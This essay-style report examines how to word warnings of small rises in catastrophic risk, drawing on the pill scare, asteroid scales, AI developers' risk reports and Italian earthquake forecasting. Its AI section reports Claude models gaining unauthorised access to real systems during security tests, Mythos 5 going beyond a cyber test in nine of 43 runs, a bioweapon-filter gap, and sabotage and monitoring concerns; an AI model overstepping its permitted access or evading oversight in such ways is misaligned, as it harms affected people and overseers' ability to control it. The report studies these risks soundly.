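Triggers based on risk also give people a reason to produce low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. Experts' estimates of AI risk vary widely, which leaves plenty of room to do so. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and use risk thresholds to help decide where to set them. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions without settling them automatically.

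But a capability threshold can miss evidence it wasn't designed to measure, or leave evaluators unable to tell whether a model has crossed it. The AI developer Anthropic had both problems with its 2023 safety policy, which tied stricter safeguards to specified capabilities. Anthropic (2026) reported that the policy's capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

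Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. This makes sense under the cost-loss rule, because Anthropic was able to apply them and didn't need to be sure. But it found that the same uncertainty left it with a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act, so a trigger can work well enough for the organisation that set it and still fail as a public warning.

Its replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies more on scheduled reports. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, whatever it has found. A report can therefore describe a slow rise in risk before it crosses any threshold, and publication is not in itself a warning. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses certain risks that "significantly exceed" those it has already analysed.

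The word "significantly" brings back discretion, as does a threshold for faster AI research that is met if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. Evaluators need some discretion to act on evidence that no one foresaw. It does less damage if they may use it to warn before a trigger is met, giving their reasons, but not to stay silent once it has been met.

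## Stating a small increase in words and numbers

An evaluator who decides to warn also has to choose the wording, because readers would react very differently to two accurate descriptions of the same risk. In the running example, the evaluator could write "the risk of a catastrophic epidemic has risen fivefold" or "there is a 98.5% chance of no such epidemic this year."

### Relative or absolute risk

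In October 1995, Britain's drug regulator warned that the newest contraceptive pills, called third-generation pills, carried a higher risk of blood clots than older ones. The public heard that the risk had doubled, which was true, but the increase was from about one woman in 7,000 to about two in 7,000.

Perhaps one in twenty women on the pill stopped taking it, according to a population study reported by The Independent. Conceptions jumped, and the abortion rate among women aged 15 to 44 rose from 14.5 to 16 per 1,000 between October 1995 and June 1996. Pregnancy and abortion both raise the risk of clots by more than the newer pills did, so some women who stopped probably increased the risk they were trying to avoid.

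Besides the missing absolute figures, the timing of the regulator's letter was a mistake. Mansour and Szarewski (1999) note that many doctors received it only after the story had reached the news, which made it hard for them to reassure anyone. The population study's author thought it very likely that the scare had some effect, but nobody can say how much of the rise in abortions came from the way the regulator presented the risk.

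The ratio that caused the panic held up, but the absolute figures look less reliable. Nearly twenty years later, The Conversation described a larger study that again found newer pills carried about twice the risk of older ones. In that account, 3 to 5 women in 10,000 develop clots each year without the pill, older pills double that, and newer pills double it again. Switching from older to newer pills would then add 6 to 10 cases per 10,000 women a year. If the 1995 figures are also yearly, that is four to seven times the original "one in 7,000".

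Absolute risk reported alone doesn't show readers that the risk has changed, though reporting absolute risk is the usual lesson from the pill scare. Suppose an evaluator issues a warning because the chance of a human-caused epidemic this year has risen fivefold to 1.5%, but reports only the 1.5%. Someone who had vaguely assumed a risk of 1% or 2% will see no news in it, and someone who had never thought about it may round it down to nothing.

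Demichelis and Ongaro (2024), in *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty*, review research suggesting that people give too much weight to low probabilities but ignore those below some personal threshold. If 0.3% and 1.5% are both below a reader's threshold, the reader will treat both as zero. Demichelis and Ongaro therefore think the usual advice might have to be reversed for rare disasters. A relative risk may get a stronger response because it hides how low the starting risk was.

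Someone who deliberately gave only the relative increase in a warning would be repeating the pill scare. "Five times" could also describe a rise from 0.0003% to 0.0015%, and readers can't compare it with a cost-loss ratio. "From 0.3% to 1.5% a year, a fivefold rise" is hardly longer, and it gives readers both the relative increase and the probabilities they need for that comparison.

### Percentages or frequencies

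A *natural frequency* is a count of cases in a group of a stated size, such as 15 in 1,000. Demichelis and Ongaro report wide agreement that people reason better with natural frequencies than with percentages, because the counts show the base rate. Suppose a town has 100,000 vaccinated people and 100 unvaccinated people, and 50 from each group are in hospital with a disease. That is 50 in 100,000 of the vaccinated and 50 in 100 of the unvaccinated. The vaccine can look useless if you are told only that 50% of the patients had it.

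An error in another of their examples supports their case. If 13 people in 1,000 fall ill when they follow a hygiene rule and 16 in 1,000 when they don't, the difference is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3 percentage points. When Demichelis and Ongaro convert the example to percentages, they give the difference as 0.033%, about a tenth of the right answer.

Much of the evidence for natural frequencies comes from puzzles in which people have to combine several probabilities. A reader of the epidemic warning has an easier task, so natural frequencies may help less. Demichelis and Ongaro add that stating a tiny base rate more clearly does little to change behaviour.

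The evaluator's choice of frequency also matters. The two risks in the running example are about 1 in 333 and 1 in 67, and people seem to find risks larger in this "1 in X" form than in other forms. Dickson, Espa and colleagues surveyed 534 residents of Trento, Italy, in *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*. One group read that immigrants had increased from 1 per 40 inhabitants to 1 per 15, and another that the rate had increased from 2.5% to 6.6%. The increase seemed high or very high to 76.5% of the first group and 54.1% of the second.

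One explanation is that people look at whichever number changes. That number fell by 25 in one version and rose by only about 4 in the other. The contrast would be larger in the running example, where the denominator falls by 266 and the percentage rises by 1.2 points.

The Trento survey can't show which group had the distorted impression, because there is no correct answer to whether immigration rose by a "high" amount. Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *“1-in-X” bias*, used a task that had a correct answer. They told 975 people about the risk of catching diseases abroad, such as a chance of malaria in Kenya given as either 1 in 13 or 7 in 91. In the four of their five experiments that asked for a numerical estimate, people overestimated the risk by an average of 6.0 percentage points with "1 in X" and 3.5 points with the larger numbers. People were also slightly more inclined to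 cancel the trip with "1 in X", and those who were good with numbers were no less susceptible.

The effect is small. It was statistically significant in only one of those four experiments, although it was significant when Sirota and colleagues pooled the results. Dickson and colleagues cite an earlier Italian study that didn't find it. The cause is also uncertain. Savadori and Pighin (2025) found in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* that people can picture a "1 in X" risk more easily.

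A simpler reason to avoid the "1 in X" format when warning of a rise is that readers have to work out that 1 in 67 is more than 1 in 333. With "3 in 1,000" and "15 in 1,000", the larger risk has the larger number.

### Words or numbers

An epidemic with a yearly chance of 0.3% is unlikely, and so is one with a chance of 1.5%. If the risk rises from the first figure to the second and an evaluator calls it "unlikely" both times, the evaluator has reported no change. "Very unlikely" has the same problem.

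People also disagree about what the words mean. In one of the financial adviser experiments mentioned earlier, people who read that a stock was "unlikely" to rise put the chance at 48% on average, though the researchers meant about 25%. (Some of them may have given the chance that it wouldn't rise.) Other people take the word to mean almost "impossible". *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, describes studies in which people saw a chart of possible outcomes and completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to pick a distance beyond anything on the chart.

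Jenkins and colleagues tested how an expert's credibility changes when an unlikely event occurs. In the first of three experiments, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist described the chance of lava travelling 3.5 km as "unlikely", as "20% likelihood", or as both, with either the word or the number first. The participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the volcanologist seemed before and after learning that the lava had gone that far.

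The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, least with the number alone and most with the word alone. Adding "(20% likelihood)" after "unlikely" helped little, probably because the word, as mentioned earlier, emphasizes the event not happening. However, the damage appeared only in the ratings. When the same expert repeated the forecast two years later in the story, the wording made no difference to whether people thought the city should evacuate.

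In the financial adviser experiments, with 258 and 601 participants, people thought better of an adviser who had used a number if the unlikely event happened, but better of one who had said "unlikely" if it didn't. An event with a 1.5% probability has a 98.5% chance of not happening, so a warner who cared only about reputation would choose the word.

Readers still need the number to decide what to do, so the warner should give it and then say that the event probably won't happen. This may recover some of the effect of the word "unlikely" while still telling readers the size of the risk. The adviser experiments suggest that the warner should also state the advice, because people found that numbers gave them a clearer idea of the probability than of what the adviser was recommending. These suggestions are partly guesswork, because the lowest probability in any of these experiments was 20%,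 and people may react differently to 1.5%.

### The length of the window

Demichelis and Ongaro describe two opposing effects of the time period used to state a risk. A risk per day feels closer than a risk per year, so people take it more seriously. But people also respond to large counts, so 3,650 car accidents a year can sound worse than 10 a day. The evidence they cite suggests that the large count usually has the stronger effect, at least until the period is longer than a lifetime. A risk spread over 500 years seems less relevant to people than one spread over 50.

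A warner could exploit this easily. If the yearly risks stay constant, all of these rows describe the same rise:

| Window | Old risk | New risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.0008% | 0.004% | 5.0 |
| One year | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5.0 |
| Ten years | 3% | 14% | 4.7 |
| Fifty years | 14% | 53% | 3.8 |

Without a stated time period, "a 14% risk" could mean the old risk over fifty years or the new risk over ten. The fifty-year row has the largest percentage but the weakest support, because it depends on an annual risk that has just quintupled staying constant for fifty years. One year is a sensible default for an evaluator who expects to revise the estimate next year.

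### Showing disagreement

Jenkins and colleagues compared ranges with single numbers in their other two experiments, which had 243 and 246 participants and used stories about a flood and a forest fire. Experts who said "10–30% likelihood" lost no more credibility when the event happened than experts who said "20%". Narrowing the range to 15–25% made no significant difference. The experiments gave no sign that a range makes experts look unsure of themselves, as some warners worry it will. Earlier research is mixed, with people finding ranges more honest in some studies and harder to understand or more worrying in others.

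Reputation is therefore a poor reason to leave out the range, but a range can also mislead. If everyone in the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey accepted a fivefold rise, the middle half of their estimates would move from 0.005–1% to 0.025–5%. These ranges overlap so much that a reader could reasonably conclude that nobody knows whether the risk has risen, even though the experts would agree on the increase and disagree only about the level. The person giving the warning should say whether the level or the increase is in doubt, and give a range for the ratio too if experts disagree about it.

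### Two scales for asteroids

Astronomers have two scales for reporting small probabilities of disaster. One of them, the Torino scale, is for the public and combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do into a whole number from 0 to 10. Zero means no meaningful hazard, levels 2 to 4 mean that astronomers should pay attention, and levels 8 to 10 mean that a collision is certain.

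The Palermo scale is for specialists, and compares the asteroid with the ordinary background risk:

PS = log₁₀ [ p / (f × T) ]

p is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it might happen, and f is the average number of impacts per year with at least the same energy. Astronomers estimate f as 0.03 × E^(–0.8), where E is the energy in megatons of TNT. A score of 0 means the asteroid is as dangerous as the background risk over the same period, 1 means ten times as dangerous, and –2 means a hundredth as dangerous.

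Asteroid 2024 YR4, whose warning notice appeared in the previous section, shows how differently the two scales can describe one object. Assuming an impact energy of 8 megatons, which is reasonable for an asteroid about 60 metres across, the formula gives these scores:

| Date (2025) | Chance of hitting Earth | Torino | Palermo | Share of background risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | 1.3% | 3 | –0.5 | 29% |
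| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 | –0.2 | 70% |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 | –3.0 | 0.1% |

The Torino level stayed the same while the odds of impact more than doubled. For an asteroid that could destroy only a local area, level 3 covers everything from a 1% chance to near certainty, so the public would still have seen a 3 if the chance had reached 50%. The Palermo rating was below zero even at its peak, because Earth's average chance of an impact at least that large over those eight years was about 4.5%, higher than the chance that this asteroid would hit.

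News reports relied on superlatives. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026) called the asteroid "the most dangerous space rock ever discovered", while ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) called it the most dangerous found in the last 20 years. The two descriptions differ in whether they take size into account. Apophis, a much larger asteroid discovered in 2004, briefly reached level 4 on the Torino scale, although its chance of impact peaked at 2.7%, slightly lower than 2024 YR4's.

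The rise in the odds was also less ominous than it sounded. Astronomers start with a wide band of places where the asteroid might pass, and new observations narrow it. If Earth takes up 1% of the band, the chance of impact is about 1%. If the band shrinks to a third of its width and still includes Earth, the chance rises to about 3%. If it shrinks again and Earth falls outside it, the chance drops to almost nothing. A near miss and an impact can look the same until that last step, so a notice reporting rising odds should explain that they often rise before falling to almost zero.

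After the estimated chance of an Earth impact fell sharply in February 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. Astronomers ruled that out after observing the asteroid with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), it will pass the Moon at a distance of about 22,900 km, and its updated orbit also rules out a collision with Earth in the next 100 years.

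An evaluator could adapt either scale to epidemics, but each would leave out some information. In the running example, the log ratio of the new risk to the old is log₁₀(5), or about 0.7. (The Palermo scale compares only the added hazard with the background, so its closer equivalent is log₁₀(1.2/0.3), or about 0.6.) Specialists could use this single number to compare a rise in epidemic risk with a rise in some other risk. But like "five times", it doesn't show how large the risk is, since a rise from 0.0003% to 0.0015% also scores 0.7, and most readers don't think in logarithms. A Torino-style level would be easier to understand, but a country with a cost-loss ratio of 1% couldn't tell from a "3" whether to act.

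### A model notice

The notice below is for the running example. It uses the range worked out above, which assumes that the experts agree about the ratio.

> We estimate a 1.5% chance (15 in 1,000) that people will cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in the next 12 months. This is five times our previous estimate of 0.3% (3 in 1,000). We raised it because an AI system has matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Experts agree that the risk has risen but disagree about its level, with half of their estimates falling between 0.025% and 5%. Health ministries should check their vaccine and mask stocks, and sellers of synthetic DNA should screen every order. Other readers don't need to do anything. By far the most likely outcome is no such epidemic.

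## How AI developers and evaluators have reported rising risk

AI developers' own reports look quite different from that notice. Since October 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly rated the danger of *misalignment* in its models, where a model acts in ways its developers would reject. Anthropic worries mainly that a model used heavily inside a company or government could tamper with the work there, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. The ratings have gone up, but Anthropic gives them in words rather than numbers.

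### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's summer 2025 models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* used almost the same phrase, "very low but not negligible", for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Anthropic believed that the model had no dangerous goals that it pursued consistently, and that it wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the tests.

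The wording changed in April, when Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic thought this was the best-aligned model it had released, but it was also much more capable than Opus 4.6, worked more independently and was better at getting round restrictions. Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors posed a significant risk with this model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for much stronger models.

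A better-behaved model can still be riskier, because the risk depends on both how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed. If better training halves the chance of an attempt, but greater skill triples the chance that an attempt succeeds, the risk rises by 50%.

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the document of test results that comes with a release) mistakenly rated the risk "low". Anthropic corrected the rating to "very low" on 25 June, and by August had deliberately raised it to "low".

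Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the August change. Anthropic thought its individual claims still implied a very low risk, but it rated the risk "only low due to increased uncertainty", as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

That is a legitimate reason to raise a probability. Suppose an evaluator was sure that a risk was 0.1%, and now thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 2%. The average, weighted by likelihood, is 0.29%, nearly three times the old figure, although 0.1% is still the most likely value. But readers who are told only that the risk is "low" can't tell whether it has tripled or hardly changed. Anyone who first read the series in August would probably have found "low" reassuring.

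### What the words leave open

None of these ratings includes a probability or a time period. The February and April reports do give one number, for the size of the harm. Anthropic gives priority to cases where a model could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, such as a proportional increase of 50% or more. A 50% increase would raise a 10% chance of catastrophe to 15%. "Very low" describes the likelihood that a model causes such an increase. In this example, if "very low" means 1%, the model adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and if it means 5%, the model adds 0.25.

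In August, Anthropic made its argument more formal by dividing misalignment into types and considering how likely each was to occur, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm the company's defences would fail to stop. This resembles the causal chain for epidemics, but with phrases instead of numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August calls severe misalignment that is widespread but undetected "very unlikely", and calls the resulting harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" can mean anything from 1% to 10%, and "somewhat likely" anything from 50% to 75%, the chance of unmitigated harm is between 0.25% and 5%, so two reasonable readers who accept the same wording could differ by a factor of twenty.

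The ratings also cover slightly different things. In February, Anthropic included harm from honest mistakes in high-stakes situations and listed eight routes to sabotage. In April it excluded honest mistakes and considered only six routes, partly because few outside customers had access to Mythos Preview. The August report went back to eight routes but still excluded honest mistakes. If that exclusion affected the August rating, it should have lowered it, so the increase from February may understate the rise in risk.

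Sometimes the baseline is wrong. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in those filters that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. After finding the gap, Anthropic revised its February verdict on biological weapons for the worse. It published the revision in August, months after the gap had closed and that part of the danger had fallen. A warning should distinguish between a risk that has risen and one that was always higher than the evaluator thought.

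### One company or the whole industry

The February report deals with the problem of comparison in an unusual way. For each danger, Anthropic considers two quantities. The "marginal" risk is what its own systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. The "absolute" risk is what the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. (This is a narrower meaning of "absolute risk" than the probability of a catastrophe over a stated period.)

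Suppose there are five developers. Anthropic adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and each of the other four, being less careful, adds 0.7. If these small risks simply add up:

| Quantity | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| What Anthropic adds | 0.2 points |
| What five developers like Anthropic would add | 1.0 points |
| What the five actual developers add | 3.0 points |

The middle figure is useful because it keeps a developer from excusing its own risk by pointing to worse rivals. If every developer used that excuse, risk could build up through a series of small releases, as in the earlier example of three developers. But a government preparing for a catastrophe needs the bottom figure, which neither of Anthropic's two quantities provides. The February summary table also gives only one rating for each danger, without indicating which quantity the rating describes.

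### METR's second opinion

Readers who can't tell what a rating means may still trust an outsider who has seen more of the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports.

METR has usually agreed more with Anthropic's conclusions than with its arguments for them. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research "very low". This is the risk that AI speeds up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power or escape human control. In the spring, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating. Besides the report, METR had seen an internal review, some of the company's monitoring results and details of a staff survey.

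In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August misalignment rating on METR's behalf. METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low, according to a heading in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The reviewers describe their work as fairly lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions.

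If a reviewer accepts a rating but not the argument for it, the public has to rely on the reviewer's judgement. That may be reasonable, but it makes a small increase easy to miss. Two reviewers could agree that a risk is "low" while one thinks it has doubled since the last report and the other thinks it hasn't changed.

### What a few quiet weeks can show

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It wrote that weeks of deployment without a major incident had increased its confidence. How much those weeks should count as evidence depends on the kind of problem METR was worried about.

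Take four weeks, roughly the time between Anthropic's report and METR's review, and compare a trouble-free model with several less comforting possibilities:

| Possibility | Chance of four quiet weeks | How far they favour a trouble-free model |
|---|---|---|
| A major incident every four weeks on average, always noticed | 37% | 2.7 to 1 |
| The same, but people notice only one in five | 82% | 1.2 to 1 |
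| One major incident a year on average, always noticed | 93% | 1.08 to 1 |
| A 1.5% yearly chance of a catastrophe | 99.9% | 1.001 to 1 |

The weeks without visible trouble were decent evidence that such trouble was infrequent, and METR was right to take some comfort from them. But they were almost no evidence against a rare catastrophe, and even weaker evidence against the kind of sabotage in Anthropic's reports, where a model might poison a later model's training data and nobody would see the harm for months.

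The second row matters because incidents are easy to miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and announced them in July. The search had missed some transcripts, and the company came across the fourth case only in August, while collecting material for METR.

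That fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and took place in January, before METR wrote about the quiet weeks. It happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about deployment, but it shows that a period can look quiet because nobody has checked where the incidents occurred.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The lack of other known incidents is much better evidence that none occurred now that Anthropic has searched for them, though the search depended partly on one Claude model recognising misconduct by others.

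The same problem affects Anthropic's broader argument that if its earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals, it would probably have seen signs by now. If such a model had a 90% chance of showing signs, seeing none would favour a safe model by 10 to 1. If the model were good at hiding them and the chance were only 20%, the ratio would fall to 1.25 to 1. The August argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", and Anthropic acknowledges that this claim could be wrong.

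### Almost twice as fast

Automated research is easier to quantify than misalignment because evaluators can measure how quickly models improve. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. The public version of the August report reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

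The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess but left out the doubt, which was the most important part because the threshold was exactly two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it judged that the August report had understated the acceleration, and that those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

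In METR's own assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised the team. One analysis, based on a combined score from many benchmarks, gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

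This is close to a complete report of an increase, with a ratio, a range, a baseline period and METR's explanation of which kinds of work it covers. But it measures the speed of progress, and nobody has worked out how much a doubling adds to the probability of a catastrophe. Readers also have to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, in which case more alarming evidence may be harder to publish.

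On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It makes sense to base a warning on an expectation, because a developer that waited to observe a dangerous acceleration might have little time left to respond. But outsiders can check an expectation only if the developer gives a figure and a date.

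### "Cannot rule out"

Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The phrase "could not rule out" describes the evidence and is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. If a company considers a capability ruled out when its probability is below 5%, the phrase covers any probability from 5% to near certainty.

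In the epidemic example, suppose an evaluator can't tell whether a new model has the ability that would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. The overall risk is 0.36% if there is a 5% chance that it does, and 1.02% if there is a 60% chance. The evaluator could say that it "cannot rule out" the ability in either case, but a country with a cost-loss ratio of 1% should buy protection only in the second.

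A developer may also be unable to rule out a risk because its tests have stopped working. Anthropic was less confident in part of its August assessment because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as Axios quotes the report. A developer's statement that it cannot rule out a risk can therefore result from either a more dangerous model or a test that no longer works. A company that ran no tests could never rule out a risk.

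The phrase is a better reason for the developer to take precautions than for outsiders to do so. A developer can act without being sure, as Anthropic did when it applied safeguards under its 2023 policy, but outsiders who have to pay for their own precautions need to know more.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran on Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

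Readers can use that count to calculate a rate of about 21%, though with only 43 runs, the true rate under those conditions could easily be anywhere from 11% to 35%. To show that the risk had risen, the institute would also need a count for an older model on the same challenge. Even if the older model had misbehaved in three of 43 runs, the threefold difference could be due to chance.

Judged by what a reader would need in order to understand a rise in risk, the statements compare as follows:

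| Statement | Size of the rise | Period it covers | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April: "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Direction only | Not stated | Earlier models |
| Anthropic, August: "low" | One step up in words | Not stated | Earlier reports, with a different scope |
| OpenAI on Astra: "cannot rule out" | None | Not stated | None |
| UK AI Security Institute: nine of 43 runs | None, but gives a rate | The test runs | None |
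| METR: about twice as fast | Factor of 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | Up to October 2026 | March 2024 to October 2025 |

April's wording is better than August's in one respect, because it at least makes clear that the risk has gone up.

### The case for words

Developers have good reasons to avoid putting a number on the risk. As with extinction, there are no past misalignment catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Acceleration is easier to measure, yet METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence on it. A figure such as 0.4% would imply more knowledge than anyone has, and journalists would probably repeat it without the reasoning.

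Describing a risk in words also lets readers examine the reasoning behind it, which a probability alone does not. Anthropic set out its August case as a series of claims, so Mowshowitz could accept that widespread hidden misalignment was very unlikely but reject the claim that the company would probably limit the harm if such misalignment existed. He argued that if the company had failed to detect the problem, it was unlikely to have dealt with it.

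These are good arguments against a single precise figure, but they don't justify leaving out the size of the change in risk, which is often easier to judge than the level. In April, Anthropic called the risk higher than for previous models. It could have added "probably between one and a half and four times as high", if that was what its staff believed. If they couldn't agree on a range, it could have reported that too, since readers might otherwise assume that a small change in wording meant a small change in risk.

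## Earthquake advisories in Italy and Japan

Seismologists can put a number on a small rise in the risk of a disaster, which AI developers mostly can't do. Earthquakes cluster, so one earthquake makes others nearby more likely for days or weeks. Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011) explain in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* that the probability of a large earthquake can vary by orders of magnitude over such short periods and still typically stay below 1% a day.

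A rough calculation shows why. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. Suppose a moderate earthquake triggers, on average, ten others of magnitude 4 or more over the next week. On average, about one of them will be magnitude 5 or more, 0.1 will be magnitude 6 or more, and 0.01 will be magnitude 7 or more, which means about a 1% chance of a major earthquake. If the usual chance in that area is 0.01% a week, the risk has risen a hundredfold, but there is still about a 99% chance that no major earthquake will follow.

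### L'Aquila

Small earthquakes shook the city of L'Aquila in central Italy for months before April 2009. A local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was alarming people by predicting a large one from measurements of radon gas. After a tremor of about magnitude 4 on 30 March, the government's advisory commission on major risks met in the city. Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, said in a television interview that scientists considered the situation favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed with the interviewer that people could relax over a glass of wine.

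This was wrong, because a run of tremors makes a large earthquake more likely. At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the city and killed 309 people. Some of the bereaved said that their relatives would once have followed the local tradition of going outside after a strong tremor, but had stayed indoors that night because the authorities had reassured them.

In the trial that followed, prosecutors accused the defendants of assessing the risk carelessly and giving the public false comfort, though many people remember the case as a prosecution of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that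 outcome a year later.

A large earthquake was unlikely when De Bernardinis spoke. If none had struck for another few years, hardly anyone would have remembered the interview, and those who did might have praised him for calming people down. Because rare disasters usually don't happen, people nearly always conclude afterwards that an unjustified reassurance was right and a justified warning was wrong.

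### The commission's recommendations

After the earthquake, the Civil Protection Department appointed an international commission, led by the seismologist Thomas Jordan, to work out what seismologists could usefully tell the public. Jordan and colleagues distinguish a *prediction*, a definite statement that an earthquake will or won't happen in a given place, period and range of magnitudes, from a *forecast*, which gives a probability. By that definition, Giuliani and De Bernardinis both made predictions.

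The commission reviewed the signals that people have proposed as reliable signs of a coming earthquake, including radon, changes in groundwater and strange animal behaviour. It found that none had yet produced a successful method of short-term prediction. It therefore recommended *operational earthquake forecasting*, in which an official service keeps updating the probabilities and makes them available. The commission wanted:

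- open, authoritative and timely information for the public about short-term probabilities;
- models that experts have reviewed, tested on past earthquakes and keep testing on new ones;
- standard alert procedures, with probability thresholds based on costs and benefits, including hard-to-measure ones such as psychological preparedness.

None of the six countries the commission surveyed, including Japan and the United States, had a full national service of this kind in 2011. The commission judged long-term models more important than short-term forecasts for preventing damage, because long-term models guide building codes and the strengthening of old buildings.

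Some seismologists opposed publishing low short-term probabilities at all. *Experts defend operational earthquake forecasting, counter critiques* (2014) summarises a reply by Jordan and three colleagues to critics who had called the practice ineffective, distracting and dangerous. The critics' worries included panic, and people tiring of forecasts and ignoring them. There is a good argument for calling the practice distracting, because collapsing buildings cause many earthquake deaths and nobody can strengthen a building in the week that a forecast covers.

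Jordan and colleagues replied that probabilities can change by a factor of 100 or more, and that people deserve to know this when they decide how to live with the threat. They thought the critics underestimated the public's ability to recognise an authoritative source and make sensible decisions. They accepted that the uncertainties might be hard to explain, but concluded that "not communicating is hardly an option". L'Aquila supports that conclusion, because when people are frightened and officials offer no probability, somebody else will offer a prediction.

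### Italy's forecasting system

Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology went on to build the country's first official forecasting system. It combines three statistical models and gives more weight to those that have forecast better. The models differ in detail, but all rely on clustering. A common version calculates the expected rate of earthquakes at time *t* as:

rate(t) = μ + Σ K × 10^(α(Mᵢ – M₀)) / (t – tᵢ + c)^p

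μ is the background rate, which applies even if nothing has happened recently. The sum adds a contribution from every past earthquake, where Mᵢ is its magnitude, tᵢ is when it happened and M₀ is the smallest magnitude the model counts. Seismologists estimate K, α, c and p from earlier earthquakes. A large earthquake adds much more to the rate than a small one, and every contribution shrinks as time passes. The models also spread each contribution over the surrounding area, so the system can give weekly probabilities for each square of a map.

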